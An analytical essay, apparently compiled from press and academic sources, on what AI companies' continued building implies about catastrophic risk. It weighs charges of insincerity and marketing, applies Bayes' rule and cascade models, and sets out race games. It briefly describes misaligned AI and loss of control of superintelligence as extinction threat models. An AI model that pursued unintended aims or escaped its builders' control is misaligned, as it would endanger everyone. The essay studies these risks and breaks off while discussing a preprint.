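# What the conduct of AI builders shows about the risk of catastrophe

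## The argument that builders would stop if the danger were real

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their leaders have long warned that such systems could wipe out humanity. In 2023 the chief executives of all three endorsed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’*. The companies have kept building these systems. Many onlookers conclude that either the leaders don't mean what they say or there isn't much to fear, because people who truly expected a catastrophe would stop.

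The question reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In the thread, most of which appears in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that they sound more frightened in private than in the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and still works there, answered that Coxon was right: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thinks the risk from present models is low, but he fears that superintelligence,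 AI far more capable than any human, will arise once AI systems improve themselves. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described the public's reaction as a question: why race toward a technology that its own builders believe could destroy us? It compared the situation to Boeing's head of safety telling you before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. Coxon had anticipated the question and answered it separately for each employer. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not deeply taken in what is at stake, and that people at Anthropic have, but believe they must get there first because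 nobody else will act responsibly.

In this section, a builder is a company that trains the most capable AI systems, or a person who leads or works in one. Catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or harm on a comparable scale. Much of the worry concerns misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims that its makers did not intend. Such a system might not be hostile; Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* compares it to people paving over an anthill to build a road. A risk estimate, often called p(doom), is the probability that a person gives to catastrophe. Estimates differ in the outcomes and periods they cover. Hubinger's covers the death of all humans within ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, has said 10% to 20% for extinction, with no end date in Axios' account. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,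 gives 25% to things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies.

Economists use revealed preference to infer what people want or believe from what they choose rather than what they say. If a man says the ice on a pond is safe but walks around it, his choice suggests he doubts that it is safe. AI builders show the opposite mismatch. They warn that the technology could cause a catastrophe but continue to build it.

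People mix up three claims when they ask why the builders don't stop. The insincerity charge is that builders do not believe their own warnings. The marketing charge is that they issue warnings because warnings are good for business. The insider argument is that builders know more about AI than anyone, that their conduct shows they think the risk is low, and that the risk is therefore low. Only the insider argument is about the risk itself. Suppose a witness swears that a bridge is cracked, and you find out that he never believed it. You have lost a reason to think the bridge is cracked, but his lie is evidence that the bridge is sound only if he had inspected it and privately found nothing wrong. Likewise, insincere warnings from builders are evidence that AI is safe only if the builders had examined the risk and privately concluded that it was low.

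### The charge of insincerity

In *The Big Whine*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) responds to warnings from Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company. If they really have the concern they profess, he writes, the obvious solution is to "shut the company down". He imagines a fertilizer maker that discovers its product is a carcinogen that could kill millions. You would expect the firm to warn customers who still have some in stock, and to close. If it gives the warning but keeps shipping the fertilizer by the truckload, Baker argues, its conduct doesn't fit its warning.

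This argument has force because it doesn't require guessing what executives privately believe, and they could stop building. But the fertilizer differs from AI in two ways. First, Baker's manufacturer knows that the product causes cancer, whereas Hubinger thinks the chance of catastrophe is more than one in ten, which leaves room for a good outcome. Second, closing the fertilizer plant ends the poisoning, but if Anthropic closed tomorrow, its American and Chinese rivals would presumably carry on, and a catastrophe from one of their systems would affect Anthropic's former staff along with everybody else. A builder who reasons this way may be wrong or reckless without being insincere.

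Baker himself grants that AI could conceivably lead to extinction. He ranks the danger well below that of a nuclear war started by Donald Trump, but he bases this on what he calls his "very limited expertise in AI", not on the executives' behavior.

Others demand stronger proof of sincerity. Goedecke reports the argument that anyone who believed the warnings would be bombing data centers instead of posting on Twitter. The economist Tyler Cowen's challenge, which Shapira took up in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, is "why don't you short the market?", that is, bet on a fall in share prices. Both tests assume that a belief in doom makes one particular act sensible, which isn't clear. As Goedecke says, nobody can bomb every data center in the world. A bet against the market pays only if prices fall while people are still alive to collect.

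Judging people's beliefs about AI risk by their conduct can go badly wrong, as the personal finances of people who study AI safety show. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarizes a Business Insider report on six of them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts human extinction from advanced AI at 99.9% over the next century unless humanity changes course. He still saves for retirement, because money will matter if he survives, so his savings alone would make him look like an optimist. Adam Gleave, who heads the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives a 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over the next several decades, and he is saving more because AI might take future jobs. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who puts extinction above 50% within the next decade, hasn't paid into his retirement account since he left Google about ten years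 ago.

### The charge of marketing

Baker soon turns from whether the executives believe their warnings to what they gain from them. He suspects that they want subsidies and protection from liability for lesser disasters, such as an AI that wrecks a bank's records. He adds that talk of a machine able to destroy humanity is good advertising to skeptical investors just before OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public.

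The regulatory form of the charge goes back at least to 2023, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared the push for AI regulation to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol (Fortune, 2023). In his account, Baptists supported the ban because they believed drink was ruining the country, and bootleggers supported it because they stood to get rich by selling alcohol illegally. Large companies that ask for AI regulation are the bootleggers in this comparison, but other supporters may be as sincere as the Baptists. Andreessen also thinks the danger is imaginary, for a separate reason. In the essay that introduced the comparison, he argues that AI is a technology people own and control, and that killer robots belong in the movies (Andreessen, 2023).

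Michael Serazio and Natasha Lennard make subtler cases that don't require anyone to be lying. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, reasons in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilization. He says outright that the risks can be real, but argues that doomsday talk helps the sale, "intentional or not". Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, declines to guess what the executives believe. She argues that, whatever their beliefs, talk of extinction gives them a convenient way to avoid the harms AI already does, and that it came just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing.

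Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, replies that if the warnings are marketing, they are a massive failure. Politicians used them to call for hearings and pauses. A halt to new data centers would hurt the companies just when they must grow quickly to justify their valuations. Noah Smith makes the same point through parody on his blog Noahpinion. His door-to-door salesman offers a microwave that will leave the buyer's family unable ever to work again, and mentions a 2% to 25% chance that it destroys the human race.

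Kantrowitz's reply is evidence against a deliberate campaign, but it isn't conclusive, because a campaign can backfire. It does little to weaken Serazio's argument, because the same sentence can frighten a voter and impress an investor. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and his shares would have vested after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He therefore had no stake in the company's valuation, though Kantrowitz points out that whistleblowers can make good careers from podcasts and book deals.

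The dates of the warnings are stronger evidence against the claim that they are marketing. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, in Astral Codex Ten, collects what the executives said before they had AI companies to promote. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Alexander also looks at the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for deep learning. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now campaign about the danger. Yann LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, which is the reverse of what you'd expect if worry were good for business.

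This history also fits poorly with Philip Ball's claim, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that extinction is a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". The industry may well have spread the story, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, was publishing on it by 2008. Altman's and Musk's old statements show that they voiced the fear before they had AI companies to promote, but they can't show what either man believes now.

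Even if AI leaders were proven to be stirring up fear to gain status, AI would be no less dangerous. The If Anyone Builds It web page *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that executives' schemes have no bearing on how smart machines would behave. Yudkowsky and Soares are hardly neutral, since they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, but they are right on this point.

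### The insider argument

The remaining claim is the only one that, if true, would be evidence about the risk, but few people state it explicitly. Commentators who judge the risk low tend to do so for other reasons.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, is a good example because critics of the builders might mistake him for an ally of Baker. His essay *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* treats the warnings as sincere. He is alarmed by AI agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few limits on what they may do. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could stop work on this narrow class of systems with essentially no effect on their projected revenue. He guesses that they continue because of an ideology of salvation through technology, in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. A second essay, *Superintelligence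 is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, dismisses the extinction risk on technical grounds, not because of how the builders behave. Newport argues that nobody knows how to create a superintelligence and that simply enlarging today's language models won't produce one, though that forecast is open to dispute.

Baker and Newport both think that the companies could stop, but they interpret the companies' conduct in opposite ways. Baker takes it as a sign that the executives don't believe what they say, and Newport as a sign that they believe it with religious fervor. The conduct alone isn't enough to show which reading is right, because what can be inferred from it depends on what the builders hope to gain as well as on what they fear.

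The economist Joshua Gans comes closer to an inference from conduct to risk. He starts from the premise that we are failing to slow AI down because it is too valuable economically. In the standard story, as he describes it, a superintelligence would kill us because it believed we threatened its existence. He argues that a society that won't even slow AI down poses little threat to it, so it would lack that motive. Gans therefore infers a lower danger from our failure to stop, but he bases this on the AI's motives rather than on what its builders privately believe about the risk.

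The insider argument has to be put together from its parts. In its strongest form, the argument is that builders would leave or call a halt if what they see every day pointed to serious danger. They work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and they see early training data on future models months ahead, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes. They and their families would die in the catastrophe too, and no fortune would make up for that. There are a great many of them, in rival companies, and most could find other work. Yet they stay, year after year, and this is better evidence of what they believe than anything they say. The conclusion is that the best-informed people in the world evidently think the risk is small.

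One problem with the insider argument is that Axios starts from the same privileged access and reaches the opposite conclusion, that it would be reckless not to take the insiders' warnings seriously. Anyone making the insider argument relies on builders as the best judges of AI while rejecting their warnings. This is coherent only if they have already shown that the builders don't mean what they say. The argument therefore depends on the charge of insincerity and has every weakness of Baker's case.

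### From conduct to belief, and from belief to the world

Inferring the risk from the builders' conduct takes two steps. The first is to infer from the fact that they continue that they think the risk is low. This works only if most people who thought the risk was high would act differently, and it's easy to describe people who wouldn't. *Facing AI extinction* (2023) suggests that many people might deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of killing everyone. If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes a hypothetical engineer who expects that everyone will probably die, thinks that quitting would barely change the odds, and takes the salary. Down To Earth lists more respectable motives: a belief that the benefits outweigh the risk, a belief that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building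 it, and the AI race. All of these people could sincerely believe the danger is real and still build. Observing that the actual builders continue doesn't show how many of them are like this.

The second step in the argument is that the risk is low because builders think it is low. This holds only if their opinions are reliable. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall endorses the view of Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI companies, that most of the insiders who expect doom know very little about the fields they imagine extinction coming from. Kantrowitz likewise calls their percentages guesswork. Both men say this to discount insiders' alarm, but it is just as good a reason to discount insiders' calm. Goedecke considers engineered disease the most plausible route to extinction, and a programmer who knows no virology is no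 better placed to rule out a plague than to predict one.

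## How to calculate what an act is worth as evidence

How much the builders' decision to continue should change your estimate of the risk depends on how often they would continue if the risk were high and how often they would if it were low. If nearly all of them would continue either way, you learn almost nothing from seeing them do it. With Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, you can use these two frequencies to calculate how much to change your estimate.

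### Odds and the likelihood ratio

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 of winning has a 7/12 chance. When you observe something, you work out its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Then:

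new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of an American picked at random from everyone alive on January 1, 2000. The chance that this person died during the year was 0.87%, so the odds were about 0.009. Then we learn that the person was 75 or older. Of the Americans who died that year, 57% were that old, compared with 5.6% of those who survived. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 10, which raises the odds to about 0.09 and the chance of death to about 8%. Age is strong evidence of death here, yet the person very probably survived. The likelihood ratio measures how far an observation should move an estimate, but the final estimate also depends on the starting one.

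### The two-link calculation

To apply the rule to AI builders, you need to put numbers on how the risk affects a builder's belief and how that belief affects the builder's conduct. Every number below is illustrative, because nobody has a record of how often builders stop when AI is dangerous and how often they stop when it isn't. A doctor, by contrast, can look up how often a medical test gives a false alarm.

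Suppose the risk of catastrophe is either high, say at least one in ten, or low, and you start by considering the two equally likely. Suppose also that the head of an AI company has a 0.6 probability of believing the risk is high if it is high, and a 0.2 probability of believing so if it is low. If she believes it is high, she continues building AI with probability 0.8, perhaps because she expects her rivals to build it anyway. If she doesn't, she continues with probability 0.99.

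She can continue while worried or continue while unworried, so you add the two:

- If the risk is high, she continues with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.876.
- If the risk is low, she continues with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.952.

The likelihood ratio is 0.876 divided by 0.952, or 0.92. When you see her continue, your probability that the risk is high falls from 50% to 48%.

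A skeptic will object to the 0.8. In Dean Baker's view, someone who really expected a catastrophe would shut the company down, so the probability that a worried builder continues should be more like 0.05. With that change, the builder continues with probability 0.426 if the risk is high and 0.802 if it is low, and her decision to continue lowers the probability of high risk to 35%. That is real evidence, but a 35% chance of high risk is still not a small danger.

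To get a much lower probability, the skeptic also has to assume that builders judge the risk very well. Suppose the chance that a builder believes the risk is high is 0.9 when it is high and only 0.1 when it is low. The probability that the risk is high then falls to 14%. If builders judge the risk this well but worried ones usually continue, as assumed earlier, it falls only to 46%.

| Chance that she believes "high" if the risk is high / low | Chance that she continues if she believes "high" | "High" after she continues | "High" after she stops |
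|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.8 | 48% | 72% |
| 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.05 | 35% | 74% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.8 | 46% | 86% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.05 | 14% | 89% |

Both links have to be strong because their effects multiply. In the first row, the probability that a builder is worried is 0.4 higher when the risk is high than when it is low, and the probability that a builder continues is 0.19 lower if the builder is worried. The product of these differences, 0.076, is the gap between 0.952 and 0.876. If builders knew nothing about the risk, or if worry never changed what they did, the gap would be zero and their conduct would be worthless as evidence.

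The quality of a builder's judgment also limits what her conduct can show. If you could read her mind and found that she thinks the risk is low, the 0.6 and 0.2 of the first row would give a likelihood ratio of 0.4 divided by 0.8, which takes "high" from 50% down to 33%. No act of hers could take it lower, because her acts are evidence about AI only through what they show about her beliefs. Even if Baker were completely right about the link between belief and conduct, his argument would only move a skeptic from 50% to 33%. To move the skeptic further, he would have to show that executives are good judges of the risk.

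The result also depends on the starting probability, so two people could agree on every other number in the calculation and still disagree about whether AI is dangerous. In the bottom row of the table, which is the most favorable to the skeptic, a starting probability of 10% falls below 2%, while one of 90% falls to 59%.

### Why a stop tells more than a continuation

With the first set of numbers, the builder stops with probability 0.124 if the risk is high and 0.048 if it is low. Stopping is unlikely in either case, but it is 2.6 times as likely if the risk is high, so seeing her stop would raise the probability of high risk from 50% to 72%. Seeing her continue would lower it by only two percentage points.

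This lopsidedness follows from the rule in Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that your average belief after looking must equal your belief before looking. If you could expect to become more confident on average, you should be more confident already. A likely small shift one way must therefore balance an unlikely large shift the other way. Here you have a 91% chance of moving down by about 2 points and a 9% chance of moving up by about 22 points, and these cancel out.

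If you already expected the builders to keep building AI, your estimate of the risk mostly reflects that, so another year of building should barely change it.

A stop is this informative only because unworried builders in the example stop just one time in a hundred. Real companies also stop projects because the money runs out or a court orders it. If an unworried builder stopped one time in ten, a stop would raise the probability of "high" to only 57%, unless you could find out why she stopped.

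Yudkowsky illustrates the law with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches and published an attack on the trials in 1631. The court took a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. People can make the same mistake about AI builders. Someone who takes continued building as a sign that AI is safe has to accept that a halt would be a sign of danger, and can't plan to dismiss it as a publicity stunt. Someone who counts each resignation from an AI company as a warning has to count each person who stays as some reassurance, though perhaps very little, since far more people stay than leave.

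### Why five builders are not five observations

The insider argument gets much of its appeal from the number of builders who continue. That number would matter a great deal if their judgments were independent. With the skeptic's 0.05 and builders who are fair judges of the risk (0.6 and 0.2), one builder who continues lowers "high" to 35%. Five independent builders who continue lower it to 4%, because each one multiplies the odds by 0.53. But suppose all five hold the same belief because they read the same research and hire one another's staff. Then they are all right or all wrong, and all five continuing lowers "high" only to 33%, the same figure you'd get from knowing what one of them believes.

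Builders can also make the same choice because they watch each other. Two papers from 1992 showed that sensible people who learn from each other's choices can all make the same mistake. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people who choose in turn between neighboring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out knowing that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each person also has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine of the tips favor B, but the person whose tip favors A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can work out what his tip was. It cancels hers, so she relies on the 51% and also goes to A. The third person knows that she would have gone to A whatever her tip was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He and everyone after him reason as she did, and all 100 people eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain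 that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this process an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In a cascade, people do best to copy those before them regardless of what they know themselves, so nobody can learn anything from their choices.

A version of their model with AI companies shows how much a cascade matters. Five companies decide in turn whether to build. Building is worthwhile if AI is safe but not if it is dangerous, and the two are equally likely at the outset. Each company runs a private study that gives the right answer 70% of the time. It can see what earlier companies did but not what their studies found, and it tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

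Suppose the first company's study is reassuring, so it builds. The second company can infer this. If its own study is reassuring, it builds too. If its study is alarming, the two studies cancel out and it tosses a coin. Say that it builds as well. Now the third company gets an alarming result, and it works out the odds that AI is safe:

- The first company's decision multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33.
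- The second company would have followed the first 85% of the time if AI were safe and 65% of the time if it were dangerous, so its decision multiplies the odds by another 1.31, to 3.05.
- The third company's own alarming study multiplies them by 0.3/0.7, which brings them down to 1.31, a 57% chance that AI is safe.

The third company therefore builds despite its own study. It would also have built if the study had been reassuring, so the fourth company learns nothing from the third's decision. The fourth and fifth are in the same position as the third and build too.

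An outsider who treats five endorsements as independent multiplies the odds by 2.33 five times and becomes 99% sure that AI is safe. The right answer is 75%, even after five hundred endorsements. If the companies published their studies, a long enough line of them would almost certainly find the truth. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), gives a formula for what happens when they see only each other's decisions. By that formula, the line settles on the right choice 75% of the time, hardly better than the 70% that one company could manage alone. The survey also shows that if the first company to choose is slightly better informed than the rest, the others all copy it at once, so the whole line reflects a single study.

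A copied decision can still be worth something as evidence. Philosophers have debated this for a novice who has to choose between experts who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, warns against simply counting the experts on each side, relying on the principle that opinions add no weight if they aren't independent. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting is often a bad idea but denies that the principle holds in general. The example of the five companies supports Coady. The second company's decision depends partly on the first's, but it still raises the odds from 2.33 to 3.05. The decisions add nothing only from the third company on.

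AI companies don't fit the cascade model neatly. Bikhchandani and colleagues looked for real cascades in which people chose in sequence, learned from each other's acts rather than from talk, and had no penalties or shared payoffs pushing them to conform. AI companies publish research, and their staff talk and change employers, as Jacob Coxon did. If the companies pool what they know, their shared belief ought to be more accurate than any one company's, but it still counts as one belief even if five companies hold it.

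The companies are also in a race, so what each gains by building depends on whether the others build. This affects how they would respond to bad news. A cascade is fragile because it rests on a few early decisions. In the 1992 model, a public report can break it even if the report is less informative than one person's private signal. Conformity that comes from penalties or shared payoffs becomes harder to break as more people join. A race could well work this way, so builders who carry on after an alarming discovery haven't necessarily examined it and found it unconvincing.

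The same caution applies to the thousands of employees. An engineer who joins an AI company partly because many clever people already work there is relying on their judgment, so her decision adds less evidence than that of someone who decided independently.

### Whether direct evidence makes conduct irrelevant

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would consider most of this a distraction. They argue on the If Anyone Builds It page about fear-mongering that executives' motives have no bearing on how smart machines would behave.

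This is mostly right as a claim about causes. If your neighbor refuses to drink from his well, his refusal doesn't poison the water. Motives might have some effect on how dangerous an AI is, because executives decide how much testing to do before a release, and one who cares only about being first may build a more dangerous system. But Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody can currently make a superintelligence safe, and if that is true, its builder's motives hardly affect the danger.

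It is too strong as a claim about evidence. Your neighbor's refusal to drink the water may be how you learn that it is bad. His motives matter too, because his refusal is weaker evidence if he sells bottled water. Yudkowsky and Soares partly allow for this. They accept that we can learn "a little" about how far to trust the executives by asking whether talk of danger raises money, but not much about the dangers themselves.

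How much an act tells you depends on what else you know. Suppose a laboratory has tested the well, you understand the report, and your neighbor refuses to drink the water based only on that report. His refusal tells you nothing new, so its likelihood ratio is 1. In the same way, anyone who had all the builders' evidence and could judge it as well as they can would learn nothing more about the risk from whether they continue building.

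Few outsiders can assess the builders' evidence for themselves, because builders work with models that the public hasn't seen, and the published research takes years of training to judge. A researcher outside the companies can judge the published work, so she can learn from the builders' conduct only about what they know and she doesn't.

The two-link calculation shows how small that remainder could be. Suppose she has studied the published evidence and ended up at even odds. Suppose also that builders know only slightly more than she does, so that, given what she has read, the probability that a builder believes the risk is high is 0.5 if it is high and 0.4 if it is low. Even if a worried builder would continue with a probability of only 0.05, as the skeptic assumes, seeing a builder continue lowers her probability that the risk is high only from 50% to 46%. Builders know much more than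 someone who can't assess the published work at all, so the same act should move that person further.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves use people as evidence. On the same page, they mention the alarm of a Nobel laureate, the most cited living scientist, a steady trickle of whistleblowers and hundreds of nervous researchers, and call it naive to dismiss the danger in these circumstances without looking at the arguments. They also stress that many of those who warn about AI have no corporate incentive to do so. This is sound reasoning about likelihood ratios, since people with nothing to gain are less likely to raise a false alarm. But if scientists' alarm is a reason to take the danger seriously, builders' conduct is also relevant in principle, though it may be much weaker evidence.

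Their advice to judge the arguments directly is good for readers who can follow it. Someone who can't tell a good argument about machine learning from a bad one is in the position of Goldman's novice. She also has to treat their book as the testimony of two people and decide how far to trust them.

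## What continuing reveals about a builder's beliefs

The likelihood ratio of a builder's decision to continue depends on how often worried builders continue. Figures such as 0.8, or the skeptic's 0.05, are guesses. A better estimate requires working out what a builder would gain and lose by stopping, and how high she would have to think the risk was for stopping to be the better choice.

### The break-even risk

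Suppose the head of an AI company can either continue or stop. The chance of catastrophe is a if she continues, and b if she stops while others go on. A future without catastrophe is worth G to her if she continued and g if she stopped. These values include everything she cares about, such as money, her standing among her peers, and how AI helps or harms other people. A catastrophe is worth zero to her.

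On average, continuing is worth (1 − a) × G to her and stopping is worth (1 − b) × g. She does better to continue if

a < 1 − (1 − b) × g/G

The right-hand side is her break-even risk, the highest chance of catastrophe at which she would still continue. It varies a great deal with what she expects to happen if she stops:

| What she expects if she stops | b | g/G | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
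| Nobody else builds it, and she loses 30% of what she values | 0 | 0.7 | 30% |
| Rivals go on, and she loses 30% | 0.19 | 0.7 | 43% |
| Rivals go on, and she loses 1% | 0.19 | 0.99 | just under 20% |

If nobody else would build the technology, stopping removes the danger, and a builder who would lose 30% of her payoff by stopping would accept up to a 30% risk of catastrophe to avoid that loss. If her rivals would go on, and she thinks they would cause a catastrophe with probability 19%, she is in danger even if she stops, so the highest risk she would accept rises to 43%.

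A builder who would lose only 1% by stopping has almost no selfish reason to continue, and she would stop if continuing added even one percentage point to the danger her rivals create. But she could still continue while believing there was a 19.5% chance of everyone dying, if her rivals created nearly all of that danger.

She may also think her company is more careful than its rivals. Then a is smaller than b, and she continues even if she gains nothing by it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example with governments. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back. China's attempt would end either in loss of control or in Chinese military dominance. The United States considers these two outcomes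 equally bad, so it accepts the 10% risk and builds.

When a builder continues, an outsider can infer that a is below her break-even risk, but not how high that break-even risk is. If Dario Amodei's estimate of 25% were his value of a, he would continue if he expected to lose 30% of what he values by stopping, but stop if he expected to lose 1% and put the risk from his rivals at 19%. To conclude that a builder thinks the risk is below 5%, you would have to know that her break-even risk is that low. It would be if she believed that by stopping she would end the danger and lose only 5% of what she values. Dean Baker's fertilizer maker is close to that position, but a company with several rivals probably isn't.

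The same formula applies to employees. Take an engineer who puts the risk at 20% and thinks her resignation would lower it to 19.99%. She stays if resigning would make her life worse by more than about one part in 8,000, assuming the world survives. Almost any job she likes meets that condition. The threshold would be one part in 5,000 if she put the risk at 50%, and about one in 10,000 if she put it at 2%, so her staying doesn't show which of these she believes.

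The result is different if an engineer cares as much about strangers as about herself. Cutting the risk of killing eight billion people by 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 lives on average, which outweighs any salary. An engineer who stays might think the risk is tiny, care mostly about her own life, or think that someone equally good would fill her post the next week.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not slow a race

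Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that if a catastrophe would strike everyone in the race alike, no catastrophe is large enough to frighten a builder into stopping regardless of what its rivals do.

His model has two players, with the United States and China in mind, who compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The winner takes a prize V and pays a cost I to deploy. The system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a loss D. In the simplest version the loser of the race gets no share of the prize, so the payoffs are:

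- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

A player wants to deploy first if leading is better than following. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's removes the loss D and leaves πV − I. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose V is 25, I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 100. The leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each would rather lead, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed. If D rises to 1,000, the leader expects to lose 190 and the follower 200, so leading is still better by 10.

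Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which players race even though they expect to lose by deploying. In the example with D at 100, players race for any prize above 12.5 but expect to gain only if it is above 37.5, so the region runs from 12.5 to 37.5. A worse catastrophe widens the region. With D at 1,000, the upper end rises to 262.5 and the lower end stays at 12.5.

Tan contrasts the AI race he describes with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so fear of a devastating war is a reason to wait. In the AI race, waiting protects neither side, because a rival's unsafe system would ruin both.

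However, only the size of the loss cancels. The chance of a safe outcome, π, is still in the formula because the leader pays I whether or not the system works. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.3 in the example, the expected prize is 7.5, less than the cost of 10, and nobody wants to lead. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster caused by AI, wouldn't slow the race by itself. He assumes that it would make players think a catastrophe would be worse. But it could also make them think a safe outcome is less likely, and in his model that can stop them.

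Fear can even speed up a player who thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. Tan models this with a "saviour premium", which is D multiplied by the difference between the two players' chances of success. If a player thinks its system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.75, the premium is 5 when D is 100 and 50 when D is 1,000. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and he connects it to the unilateralist's curse, in which the person who most overrates an act is the one who does it. A builder who thinks this way wants to get there first all the more if she thinks a catastrophe would be worse, so her decision to continue doesn't show that she is unworried.

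If a builder believes she is in a race like Tan's, you can't infer from her conduct that she thinks a catastrophe would be mild or unlikely. This doesn't excuse her conduct. Tan's players make each other worse off, and he proposes liability rules and prize-sharing to stop them.

### When a shared danger does produce restraint

Other game theorists start from a similar race and find that a large shared danger can deter players from accelerating. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that simultaneously choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries'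 payoffs fall by c.

A country that accelerates while its rival doesn't gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 16. If c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If c is 30, starting a race would leave either country worse off, so mutual restraint is stable.

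If the rival is already accelerating, though, the country incurs c whatever it does, so c drops out of its decision and it accelerates too. This is Tan's cancellation effect, occurring within his opponents' model. Tan says they disagree because his opponents study the choice before a race begins, while he studies a race already under way.

The models differ on whether a player who holds back makes a catastrophe less likely. In terms of the break-even formula, Tan's basic model sets b equal to a, while Abraham and colleagues let b be lower than a, but only if the rival holds back too. Katzke and Futerman make the same assumption when they argue that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will. They emphasize verification, such as satellite images of data centers, because a state that can see its rival holding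 back has no reason to race. Verification needn't be perfect, because the worse a race would be, the less certain a state has to be that its rival is holding back for restraint to be the better choice.

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) conclude that a state can do best by pausing even while its rival races. They assume that a system built in a race has a 15% chance of catastrophe and that one built during a pause, with maximum attention to safety, has none. They measure the harm of losing control relative to the benefit of winning safely.

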